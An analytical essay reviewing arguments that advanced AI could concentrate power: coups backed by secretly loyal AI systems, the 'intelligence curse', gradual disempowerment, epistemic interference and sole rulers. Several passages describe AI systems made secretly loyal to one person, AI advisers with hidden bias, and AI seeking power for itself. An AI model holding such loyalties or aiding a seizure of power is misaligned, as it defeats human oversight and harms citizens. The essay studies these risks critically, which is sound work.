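Orbach finds coordination theory useful but thinks Singh is wrong to dismiss ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and his data start too late to include the many coups in Europe and Japan between the world wars. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some senior officers sympathized with them. The coup became hopeless once the emperor, whom even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put it down. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station and declared victory, much as Singh would have advised. President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

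Both examples suggest that people coordinate partly around whoever they regard as legitimate. Legitimacy might not influence automated troops in this way, and whoever trained them would decide whose orders were final. A crowd surrounding a tank would also be much less able to stop it if there were no crew inside who might hesitate.

None of these cases involved troops who would obey one person unconditionally. They show that plotters have often failed because people hesitated, refused or changed sides, but not how many of those plotters would have failed anyway.

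### How regimes protect themselves

Rulers have long sought loyal forces. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria relied on family, ethnic and religious ties, built second armies to balance the regular one, and had overlapping security agencies watch each other. Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that such rival forces make coup attempts more likely to fail, although creating a new one can provoke the officers who lose influence.

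Rulers once sought loyalty by appointing relatives, and AI systems loyal to one person would provide it more easily. A cousin in charge of the palace guard can develop ambitions of his own, which is less of a worry with a machine that reliably obeys.

The research on rival forces is more encouraging, because it suggests that dividing an automated army among several commands could make a coup harder. But if all the commands used the same underlying AI model, a secret loyalty built into it could affect them all. This research is also mostly about how autocrats stay in power. Democracies have relied much more on professional norms and on the shared expectation that nobody will follow a coup leader, and both depend on having people in the ranks.

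### How rare coups are

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts worldwide between 1945 and early 2026, or about eleven a year in total. Hardly any took place in mature democracies. Research that Forethought cites finds that coups tend to happen in countries that mix democracy with autocracy. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, in *Modernization* (1997), found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, though Turkey's recent history has put that rule in some doubt. Singh, in an essay listed on the Journal of Democracy's *News & Updates* page, argues that norms against coups are starting to erode, although coups themselves are not making a comeback.

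Data on past coups do not establish that a seizure of power in a rich democracy is very unlikely, with or without AI. The usual definition of a coup leaves out the two people whom Davidson and his colleagues worry about most. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count only illegal and open attempts by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting executive. This excludes the head of an AI company, who is not part of the state. It also excludes a president who cancels an election, because he is already the executive, and Powell and Thyne left 52 such "self-coups" by incumbents out of their data.

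The low number of coups in rich democracies is therefore reassuring about generals, but it is weak evidence about presidents or company heads. For presidents, a better guide is democratic backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their power. The Forethought researchers note that this has happened in some relatively mature democracies, including Hungary, Poland and Venezuela. There is no comparable record of company heads seizing modern states, which could mean that it is very hard or that no company has yet had the means.

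### A company head or a head of state

Davidson and his colleagues name both as likely culprits, along with military officials. People who worry mainly about one or the other usually differ in their assumptions about AI progress and government.

The argument that a company head could seize power is strongest if AI progress is fast and one company gets far ahead. A big lead would make that company the natural supplier of government systems, leave outside auditors unable to check its work, and perhaps allow it to build up military force in private. The argument is also stronger if AI has replaced most of the company's researchers, since they are best placed to notice something wrong.

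A head of state does not need such a lead. He formally commands the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask that military AI obey him. He does need the army to automate, and courts and legislators to be too weak to insist on better safeguards. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar said that the main failures in this scenario would be backsliding in the government and a lack of coordination among AI companies, which could otherwise refuse to let their systems be used this way.

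Singh's findings also suggest that a head of state would be better placed to seize power than a company head. According to Orbach, Singh found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, because senior generals have the connections and influence to convince others that the outcome is settled. A president has even more standing than a general. A company head would have to persuade a country to obey someone it had never regarded as a ruler, while the government could still arrest him.

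The head of state seems more likely than the company to seize power, unless there is a large intelligence explosion. A takeover by the head of state requires fewer new conditions, and elected leaders have already dismantled democracies without AI. But a large intelligence explosion would give the company abilities that the state could not match or even assess.

The distinction could also disappear if one person had both a company head's control over the technology and a position inside the state. In one Forethought scenario, the US government merges all advanced AI development into a single project and gives its director very broad authority. He replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has them make all later systems secretly loyal to him. When the president moves towards war, the director uses the army's robots to take power.

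Some of the disagreement may be about whom people trust. Hadshar said that if you ask people whether they would rather have the US government or Google as dictator of the world, some will firmly choose the government and others Google. Those who prefer Google expect it to be more competent, while those who prefer the government point to representation and stronger checks on its power. These preferences are not evidence about which is more likely to try to seize power. That likelihood matters in practice because a measure that restrains one can strengthen the other.

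### Objections to the argument

Many people find this far-fetched. Hadshar accepts that it would be far more extreme than anything in the past, and says she would not be very concerned if AI got no better than it was at the time of the interview. But seizing power is a common human ambition, as the hundreds of successful coups show, and the only new part of the argument is the means. The takeover might not look dramatic, either. Hadshar suggests that someone who controlled secretly loyal AI systems could have them follow some orders and ignore others, without taking over a radio station.

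The objection works better against some scenarios than others. The project director scenario requires a merged national project, AI that can improve itself, the replacement of the human researchers, secret loyalties that nobody detects, and an army that deploys the resulting systems. If each were independent and had an even chance, all five would happen only about 3% of the time. They are not independent, since a big lead in AI would make several of them more likely, and this is only one path among many. Still, a detailed story can seem more probable than it is. The scenario in which a head of state benefits from an unclear chain of command requires far fewer things to happen.

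A second worry about the argument is that it underrates existing institutions. Courts, legislators and journalists all exist partly to prevent seizures of power, and armies are slow to adopt new technology. One reply, from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, is that institutions may be too slow. If a century of technological progress took place in ten years, making decisions would be like being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, or like having the Cuban missile crisis compressed into 31 hours.

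That reply only helps if progress is very fast. If it is slower, Hadshar argues, AI may already have replaced many of the officials who would have objected, and backsliding may already have weakened the institutions. She finds slow military procurement more worrying than reassuring, because an army that has barely used AI will have little experience of vetting it. A war or an arms race could then push that army to adopt AI in a hurry, and the Manhattan Project, which took only four or five years, shows how fast a military can move under such pressure.

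These replies show that institutions could fail, but not that they probably would. Slow procurement also gives legislators more time to write rules. The institutional objection seems fairly strong in a stable democracy with several competing AI companies, but it is much weaker in a country whose leader has already taken control of the courts.

Hadshar has doubts about the emphasis on coups because she thinks a seizure of power might come at the end of a long and messy process, when the world already looks very different. By then the group seizing power might be some new organisation of humans and AI systems, and plans to protect today's US government from a coup would be irrelevant. People then would also have much more AI labour to help with the problem, whereas only people today can work on what happens early.

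But even if someone seizes power late, the causes can be early. The Forethought researchers argue that the crucial time to prevent secret loyalties may be long before an army buys any AI systems, because systems inside an AI company could already be passing those loyalties on. They also think that powerful people will agree to limits more readily while nobody knows who would benefit without them. Hadshar's doubt is therefore a stronger objection to detailed plans for defending particular institutions than to early rules about whom AI systems should obey.

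## The case that power will shift without a seizure, and what economic history shows

A small group could also come to dominate a country, or the world, without breaking any laws. If AI companies supplied most of a government's income and most people's news and advice, elections might continue, but the winners might do whatever the companies wanted. This outcome is harder to check against history than a coup is, because nobody has compiled a list of cases where people gradually lost their influence. The nearest evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue and from earlier waves of automation.

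### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine gave the intelligence curse its name in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. The name plays on the "resource curse", the tendency of states that live on oil or diamonds to treat their people badly. As Hadshar summarises it for 80,000 Hours, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments today have selfish reasons to look after their citizens. Healthy people produce more and pay more tax, and contented people are less likely to rebel.
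2. As AI takes over more of the work, a growing share of tax revenue comes from AI companies instead of from workers.
3. Spending on schools and hospitals no longer pays for itself, while anything that helps the AI companies brings in money.
4. Governments gradually come to serve the companies, even if nobody loses the right to vote.

The last step is the weakest, because a government that no longer profits from healthy citizens can still lose an election. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that retired and unemployed people can vote even though they produce little, and that rich democracies broadly look after them.

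Hadshar agreed that political power doesn't rest on economics alone, but this didn't reassure her much. Only a minority of the world's people live in democracies. Beliefs about who deserves a vote could also change quickly once AI produces much of what people read, and the economy might change so fast that an election every few years hardly affects it. Qureshi raised the slower possibility that people who grow up a generation after automation might begin to wonder why they should share anything with those who contribute nothing.

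Pensioners are a good counterexample to the crudest form of the argument, that anyone who stops being useful loses their say. But no country has yet had an electorate in which hardly anyone works. Pensioners live among people who still work, strike and serve in the army, and who mostly expect to be pensioners one day.

### What oil states show

In the interview, Hadshar gave rough figures for the share of government revenue that comes from oil. In Equatorial Guinea it is about 90%, and the ruling family treats the money as its own. In the Gulf states it is about 70%. Citizens there have little political representation, and large numbers of migrant workers have very limited rights. In Norway, a healthy democracy, it is about 30%.

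Norway may have escaped the curse because its institutions were already strong. It found oil in 1969, more than fifty years after adopting universal suffrage. If that is the reason, today's established democracies have a decent chance of coping with AI. But 30% of government revenue may also be too small a share to cause the curse. Hadshar expects all government revenue to come from AI eventually, in one way or another, and in that case Norway's experience would be much less comforting.

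One commenter under *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* was confident that Norway's institutions would keep it democratic even if resource income rose to 95% of GDP. The commenter expected Norway to share enough that its poorest tenth would be better off than the richest tenth of any major Western country today, and argued that people who already have nearly everything they want gain little by staging a coup. The commenter admitted that the evidence was a sample of one. Another commenter replied that factions would still fear one another, and would have more reason to once popular revolt could no longer restrain the winner.

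Like Norway, Britain and the Netherlands were democracies when they found oil or gas, and both stayed democratic. But neither came to depend on it as much as Norway did, so they don't help decide between the two explanations.

Statistical research across many countries is divided on whether resource wealth leads to authoritarian rule. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule in 113 states between 1971 and 1997. It found tentative support for three explanations: oil governments can keep people quiet with low taxes and generous spending, they can afford large security forces, and their people are slower to move into the industrial and service jobs that tend to produce demands for democracy. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over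 long periods. It found that they did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources, so oil states may have been badly governed for reasons that predate their oil.

So the resource curse is a less secure foundation for the "intelligence curse" than the name suggests. The comparison is also imperfect, for reasons that mostly make AI look more worrying. An oil state can do without taxpayers, but it still needs soldiers and officials, and AI might replace them too. Most oil states also own their oil, so the danger is a government that needs nobody. Private companies own most advanced AI, so a government that relied on their taxes would depend heavily on them. An AI company can also threaten to move its work to data centres in another country, which is impossible with an oil field.

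The Gulf states may be the closest existing model of life after automation, at least for their citizens. Migrants do most of the work, and citizens receive generous benefits but have little say in how their rulers behave.

### Labour, wealth and the vote

The intelligence curse argument relies on the broader claim that ordinary people have political power because others need their labour. A commenter on Hadshar's September post went further, arguing that democracy exists mainly because states need people to do skilled work and fight wars.

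Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote to prevent revolution. In their account, handouts would not have been enough, because the poor had no guarantee that they would continue once the threat of revolution had passed. The vote made the promise of future redistribution believable because it gave the poor a way to enforce it.

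This theory supports one of Hadshar's main worries. She expects governments to redistribute some of the wealth from AI, but thinks people who live on handouts are much less secure than people who can go on strike. If an automated army protects a government from unrest, the government has no need to make believable promises. More hopefully, voting rights in western Europe have long outlasted any serious threat of revolution, so a right that people win while they are strong may protect them after they become weak.

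Valuable labour has not reliably brought people freedom, either. After the Black Death, workers were scarce across much of Europe. Serfdom declined in the west, but landlords in the east later tightened it. Slave owners in the Americas badly needed labour and used force to get it. Being needed gives people leverage only when they are free to refuse, and that depends on laws and who has the weapons.

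Przeworski and Limongi found that rich democracies almost never fall. AI could make every democracy richer, and that wealth might protect democracy even if AI also makes labour lose its value. But the rich democracies they studied were full of educated people whose work was valuable, so we can't tell from their data whether the wealth or the valuable work protected democracy.

### One country or company outgrowing the rest

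An actor could also become dominant simply by growing faster than everyone else for long enough. Tom Davidson explores this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative.

Suppose a country that produces 25% of the world's output, about the American share today, begins to grow by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. Its output starts at a third of the rest of the world's, and that ratio rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year.

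| Years of faster growth | Share of world output |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 15 | 92% |
| 25 | 99% |

A country's share of world output rises only while it grows faster than the rest of the world. If every country grew by 30% a year, a country that started with 25% of world output would stay at 25%.

Davidson thinks a gap could last because AI and robots would let a country turn its output directly into more labour, which would then produce more output. In the simple model he uses, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so bigger economies grow faster and speed up as they grow. Output after t years is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. If a group of trading partners produces 60% of world output and starts out growing at 6% a year, while the rest of the world starts out at 4%, the group would have 86% of world output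 after fifteen years and 98% eighteen months after that. Two months later, the model gives it infinite output, so nobody should take the final stretch literally. Davidson also notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much.

Trade among other countries could stop one country from outgrowing the rest of the world. If the rest of the world traded freely with itself, it would act as a single economy three times the size of America's, and it would pull ahead. A country therefore has to produce more than half of world output first. Davidson thinks this is plausible for the United States, because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. America's 25% share can't rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in its output relative to everyone else's would give it 73%, close to his figure of about 70%.

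The leader would also need goods it can't make alone. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Cutting off trade could temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level, although a country whose economy was about to start doubling every year might accept this.

Another obstacle is that allies might refuse to join in. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold such a group together, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

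Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. Technology is easier to copy than to invent, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques. AI companies would also want to sell their services everywhere. If American AI systems helped German factories build better robots, Germany would have those robots. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. That might happen after a coup, or if America and its allies set out to outgrow authoritarian countries.

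A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that secrets would become much easier to keep, because once AI systems do all the research, no human employee would know anything worth leaking and no human spy could join the team. That might protect the research, but the leading country would still have to stop rivals from buying its products and taking them apart.

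British history suggests that a technological lead is hard to keep. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater left anyway, having memorized the designs, and helped set up a successful cotton mill in Rhode Island in the early 1790s. Britain's lead lasted for decades, but Germany and the United States eventually caught up. A much faster technological revolution might give other countries less time to catch up.

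A lead could also become permanent if the leader claimed resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that was ahead when space technology matured might take most of the solar system's resources. It is unclear whether getting there first would be a decisive advantage, or whether others would let one country take so much.

Davidson thinks a single company could outgrow the world, but that this is less likely. It would have to turn a temporary monopoly on the best AI into physical assets before a rival caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines. A company that started with $1 trillion and a nine-month lead would have to double its holdings every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year for machines built soon after human-level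 AI. He later added that the company might start from a much more advanced level of AI, which makes faster doubling more plausible. The government would also have to let the company build enough industry to rival its army.

Even if a country did outgrow the rest, its own citizens might still share power widely.

### Gradual disempowerment

The intelligence curse and outgrowing the world both describe somebody who gains, but in the most extreme form of gradual disempowerment, every human loses. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts by observing that economies, cultures and states mostly give people at least some of what they want. It argues that this happens both because people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people to run at all. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has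 always been true.

Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a customer with coffee because they want to be paid, and she can pay because she does useful work herself. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did the work, most people would lose the income that gives others a reason to sell them coffee.

Competition would drive the change. A firm that let AI make fast decisions would outcompete one that waited for human approval. Firms and students would also stop investing in skills that AI seemed likely to acquire, so people would fall behind AI sooner. Governments could try to protect workers, but the companies that gained from automation would have more money to spend on lobbying and shaping public opinion. A state that relied on taxes from AI profits would also have less reason to resist those companies.

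In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain well off, perhaps through a basic income, but a shrinking share of the economy serves what they want. Excellent growth figures would make this change easy to miss. In the more severe outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, since each owner might only be asking it to keep up with competitors.

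One objection is that people would still own the companies, run the governments and choose what to watch, so they could change course if things were going badly. Competition limits how much one owner can do, because a company that slows down loses business to one that doesn't. Governments can do more because they can impose the same rule on every firm at once, as they did when they banned child labour. International rivalry makes this harder, though, and governments may act late if the damage is well hidden.

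The more extreme version also has a gap. If humans own all the AI systems, the owners receive the profits and can decide how to spend them. People would lose influence altogether only if ownership became a formality. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI might work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise it, and that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. If neither happens, gradual disempowerment leaves the owners with enormous power and becomes a route to rule by a few humans.

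### What earlier automation shows

Technology has often moved power from one group to another. The 80,000 Hours profile gives the examples of the printing press, which helped city merchants at the expense of the church, and factory machines, which helped capitalists at the expense of landowners. In the interview, Hadshar gives the earlier example of farming, which let families accumulate wealth and pass it on, and produced much more hierarchical societies. But new technology doesn't always favour the few, since printing broke up an old concentration of power.

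Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, despite tractors, assembly lines and computers. Kulveit and colleagues think this is because earlier machines did narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI could increasingly do both the narrow tasks and the rest of the work, and could also learn any new jobs it creates.

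The stable share is good evidence about machines that do part of the work, but very weak evidence about machines that could do all of it, which might arrive much later. Hadshar thinks manual workers could become more valuable for a while if AI takes over office work before robots can do manual work well. People might then gain leverage before they lose it, and could use the time to strengthen their institutions. But leverage would have to be fairly widespread to protect a whole population. If the economy depended on ten thousand robot technicians, they could bargain very well for themselves but might not bargain for anyone else.

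### Epistemic interference

Nearly everyone, including most of today's rich and powerful, would lose if a few people controlled everything. Hadshar gives epistemic interference as one of the main reasons they might not stop it. To stop a concentration of power, people have to notice it, agree about what is happening and act together, and AI could make each of these harder.

Some of the causes don't require anyone to intend harm. Events might move too fast for anyone to follow without AI, and companies might develop better weapons or research tools before they develop better tools for checking facts. Governments and large AI companies also have far more data than other people, and could pay for millions of AI analysts to study a question that a newspaper gives to one reporter. Powerful people could then make things worse on purpose, through secrecy, personalised lobbying or AI advisers with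 a hidden bias.

In an invented scenario in the 80,000 Hours profile, two AI companies want to merge, which would give them 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The president proposes to block the deal, but an official council, whose AI systems run on one of the companies' technology, forecasts economic disaster. Members of the public ask their own AI advisers, most of which come from the same two companies, and the advisers argue persuasively that the merger is in the national interest.

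Qureshi objected that people have always worried about misinformation. She cited research co-written by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, which found that most people still get their news from trusted mainstream sources and are harder to fool than many expect. She also doubted that anyone would trust a chatbot's opinion of the company that made it. Hadshar accepted that things could turn out fine, and that AI might make it much easier to find out the truth. But she expected people to depend on AI to filter the news as the amount of it grows. She was especially concerned about journalists and judges, because they can restrain powerful people in ways the general public can't.

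It seems more plausible that a few important groups could lose track of what is happening than that AI could brainwash the masses, but this is still the least developed of the arguments. Hadshar wrote in *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* that she had found surprisingly little analysis of how, concretely, this could happen. Persuasion experiments can test only part of the argument, since they don't measure secrecy or the speed of events. The argument is also hard to disprove, because a public that sees nothing wrong might be right or might be the victim of successful interference. Researchers could address this by testing specific predictions, such as whether AI advisers give systematically more favorable answers about their own developers.

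Hadshar doubts epistemic interference would be enough by itself to concentrate power. But she suspects it could have an early point of no return, since people who can't tell what is going on will probably fail to stop anything else.

### Whether to separate human and AI rulers

Suppose a man owns a company that AI systems run. He approves everything they recommend because he can't follow their reasoning and their recommendations have always made him richer. It is hard to say whether he or the AI has the power. Cases like this help explain why researchers working on gradual disempowerment told Hadshar that the line between human and AI power was arbitrary.

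There is a similar overlap in the argument about coups. An AI system seeking power for itself could behave just like one with a secret loyalty, the main difference being whether a person gave it that aim. The 80,000 Hours profile makes the more general point that some of the same dynamics could help either misaligned AI systems or the humans who control AI to take over.

In a September 2025 post, Hadshar drew a square with one side running from humans to AI systems and the other from deliberate power-seeking to "emergent" dynamics. She thought of both as messy spectrums and saw little use in enforcing strict boundaries. She also saw no obvious reason to prefer human rulers to AI ones, and invited anyone with strong opinions on this to argue for them.

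Many commenters under that post assumed that some humans would end up in control. They argued about whether a small class of AI owners would support everyone else out of kindness or eventually abandon them. The 80,000 Hours profile also says that the forces that could disempower all humans could instead disempower nearly all of them and leave the remaining few with extreme power.

In December 2025, Hadshar discussed the question with Nora Ammann on Forethought's podcast ForeCast, in the episode *Checks, Balances, and Power Concentration (with Rose Hadshar and Nora Ammann)*. They covered several topics, including whether humans and AI systems concentrate power differently, how difficult it is to know where power actually lies, and whether "checks and balances", Ammann's preferred frame, works better than "power concentration".

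One way to make the distinction less arbitrary is to ask what would happen if the person at the top changed his mind. He has the power if the AI systems would carry out his new orders, however rarely he gives them, and he is a figurehead if they would always ignore him or talk him out of it. This test gives a clear answer for a dictator with an obedient army, but it works much less well for the company owner, who may never disagree with his AI systems and so never learn whether they would obey him.

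The distinction between takeover by AI systems and takeover by humans also matters for predicting what people will do. The 80,000 Hours profile points out that someone planning a coup might hesitate to use AI that could turn on them. Unreliable AI would then make an AI takeover more likely and a human takeover less likely, and treating both as one risk would hide this.

### Whether anyone has to intend it

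A commenter under Hadshar's September post doubted that the distinction between deliberate and emergent concentration of power was real. The commenter argued that anything that survives has to gain some control over its future, so every system seeks power, though some do it more slowly. On that view, Hadshar's diagram should have shown time instead of intent.

Hadshar conceded that "emergent" was a vague term but rejected the proposed replacement, because plans and accidents can each be fast or slow. She instead asked whether it helps to imagine somebody consciously trying to concentrate power. She would call the process emergent if power became concentrated without any such person. She thought there was probably a better concept that she hadn't found. The commenter suggested "planned" and "unplanned", among other pairs.

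Her test is more useful than a definition on which everything seeks power, which would count a successful bakery as well as a dictator. But it gives unclear answers when people intend each step but not the result. For example, five AI companies might deliberately lobby against a new tax, each only to avoid falling behind the other four. If the tax fails and the five end up running the country, they certainly sought power, but none of them sought as much as they got.

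Intentions can also change along the way. An executive who only wanted to win a market might discover that his company could decide an election, and begin to want that power. An elected leader might weaken the courts to get one popular law passed and later find that nobody can remove him. The 80,000 Hours profile describes the line between democratic backsliding and a coup by a sitting leader as blurry and political. It also suggests that a power grab could be the last step, after economic forces have already concentrated most of the power. Whether an observer blamed a coup or the economy might then depend on how far back they looked.

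## Disagreement about what would be wrong with it

Most people would object to a small group ruling the world, however it came to power. Hadshar's own objection is based mostly on common sense and a dislike of "the feel of a universe with one single dominant actor". She calls this "very woolly", and says the question of what would be wrong with such an outcome feels less pressing to her than others about the risk.

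The intuition deserves some weight because so many people share it, but it doesn't identify what is wrong. A democratic world government would also be a single dominant actor, yet Hadshar's definition would not cover it. The 80,000 Hours profile adds more specific arguments about tyranny, injustice, lost variety and moral mistakes, but calls them more brittle than the intuition.

### Tyranny

A small group with unchecked power could do things that most people would find appalling. The profile's example is the Khmer Rouge, whose rule killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Democracies usually prevent this because a government needs a large part of the population to support its general direction. Without that check, there is reason to expect the worst, because people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and even a well-meaning ruler would be tempted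 to abandon other people's interests whenever they became inconvenient.

The best reply is that a completely secure ruler would have less reason to be brutal. Autocrats torture dissidents and close newspapers largely because they fear losing power. Tom Davidson accepts this point in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note. A world leader with extremely advanced technology and plenty of everything would gain little by mistreating people, and might behave better once in power.

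But a secure ruler would lose the reasons to help people as well as the reasons to harm them, so the outcome would depend on what the ruler wanted. The Khmer Rouge executed many people they suspected of treason, and more secure leaders might have spared some of them. Many others died of hunger, disease and overwork because the leaders wanted to remake Cambodian society, and security would not have changed that aim.

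The ruler's character therefore matters a lot. Davidson expects anyone who takes over the world to be unusually likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). The 80,000 Hours profile mentions the more hopeful possibility that someone might take power reluctantly to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI. The worry about character is strongest for deliberate seizures of power, because the owners of a company that slowly became indispensable might never have wanted to rule anyone.

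Rulers could also do terrible harm through indifference. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar took seriously the possibility of mass starvation if AI left people unable to earn wages. Rich countries already let people in poor countries starve, she said, although preventing it would cost them little.

One commenter on her forum post was much less worried. They argued that AI would make a good life so cheap to provide that even one person in control of everything would need only a little altruism to give everyone on Earth a very good one. Another commenter doubted this, since most people do little for distant strangers and the people who do more are rarely the ones who end up in power. I think falling costs make starvation under a merely selfish ruler less likely, but they don't protect people from a ruler who wants them to suffer.

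### Comfort without a say

Hadshar said that even under a generous ruler, an enlightened welfare state whose people live comfortably on handouts would be much less good than a future with proper representation and good ways of deliberating.

Whether she is right depends partly on whether having a political say matters in itself. On some philosophical views it does, so even a perfectly run dictatorship would be unjust. On others it matters only because it prevents harms such as tyranny. The 80,000 Hours profile notes that on the second kind of view, nothing would be missing under a benevolent dictator who could permanently guarantee everyone's welfare.

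No past dictator could guarantee everyone a good life, since dictators change their minds and their successors may be worse. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could let people make credible commitments that they cannot revoke. A ruler who used this technology to make that guarantee would answer the practical objection.

The objection in principle would remain. Philosophers in the republican tradition compare people in this position to a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but the slave still lives by the master's permission. An irrevocable guarantee would weaken the comparison, though the ruler alone would still have decided what to guarantee.

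Fewer rulers would probably also mean fewer values and ways of life, and many people value variety for its own sake. This seems to me the weakest of the arguments, because variety depends on tolerance as well as on the number of rulers. A dictator might let people live however they liked, and an elected majority might ban things a minority valued highly, as Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out.

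### The loss of a much better future

Another argument is that people might miss out on a much better future without noticing. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, and animals suffer very little. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that even this future could lose most of its potential value through a single moral mistake. For example, it might contain vast numbers of conscious digital beings whose owners could do as they wished with them, and everyone with a vote might be content with that.

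MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating the future's value as the product of many factors. A future that scored 80% on each of ten factors would achieve only about 11% of the best possible value, since 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. They define a future as less than half as good as a near-best one if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best one and early extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. Many people would refuse to give up the common-sense utopia for that gamble, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves do not find their conclusion intuitively obvious.

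A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a world can score low without being miserable. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises the model because, if every factor lies between zero and one, no future can be worse than nothing. The model can therefore represent a ruler who wastes the future, but not one who fills it with suffering.

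If good futures are this easy to miss, a ruler who never questions his own beliefs would probably miss them. The 80,000 Hours profile asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy.

But a surprising number of people who read *Convergence and Compromise* in draft thought a dictator might reflect and choose well. He would have superintelligent advisers to correct his factual errors and bad reasoning, and they could run billions of simulations of how his views might develop over millions of years of thought. Even a weak wish to do good might determine how he spent the riches he didn't want for himself.

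Forethought gives several reasons for doubt:

- **He might not want to know.** Politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their worldview, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong.
- **Wealth might not make him generous.** Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that.
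- **He might learn the moral truth and ignore it.** If there are objective moral facts, they may be very different from what people want. Many people already believe that they ought to give more to charity, and don't.
- **There might be no single truth to find.** In that case, different people's reflection could lead them to very different places. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart.

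The figures on billionaires are only weak evidence about someone who owns galaxies. But together, these doubts make it hard to rely on a dictator's good judgement.

Most voters don't spend their lives looking for the moral truth either, and the 80,000 Hours profile concedes that a ruler who cared about it might reflect more than the world otherwise would. So anyone arguing against a sole ruler needs a reason to think that many unreflective people would do better than one.

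### Why sharing power might help

One reason is that a larger group is more likely to include somebody with the right values. Suppose one person in a thousand has them. A randomly chosen ruler would have a 0.1% chance of having them. A random group of ten would have about a 1% chance of including at least one such person, and a random group of a thousand a 63% chance. But real ruling groups are not random, and a coup leader's friends would probably share many of his mistakes.

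One member of a group of a thousand could be outvoted on everything but might still get a lot by trading. For example, if most people wanted a pleasant life in the Milky Way and a small minority cared equally about every galaxy, the minority could take the distant galaxies and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives another reason that holds even if everyone is fairly selfish. It considers a good that everybody values a little for moral reasons, such as flourishing new civilisations. Each person would much rather spend money on private projects, such as simulated copies of themselves. But if ten billion people agree to contribute together, each dollar a person gives up puts ten billion dollars into the shared good.

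In the worked example, a person's utility is √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g, where x is the person's spending on basic goods, y is their spending on private projects, and g is the world's spending on the shared good. The world has $100 trillion to spend.

| Who controls the money | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ruler | $400 | Almost all | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
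| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dollar adds 0.025 to a person's utility if it goes to a private project, but only 5 × 10⁻¹² if it goes to the shared good. The first number is five billion times the second, so the shared good is worth buying only if at least five billion people act together. If people cared only a few thousand times more about their private projects, a few thousand rulers would be enough. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible.

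This is the closest the literature comes to calculating how many rulers are too few, but the result depends heavily on the assumed preferences. If people spend a fixed share of their money on shared goods whatever the price, as many seem to do today, the number of rulers makes no difference. If people's private wants are easy to satisfy, one ruler might spend more on shared goods than billions of people would, because only one person's wants have to be met first. Sharing power also helps in the table only if people can act together. Forethought thinks this would probably require a government that can tax them, since each person would prefer to let the others pay.

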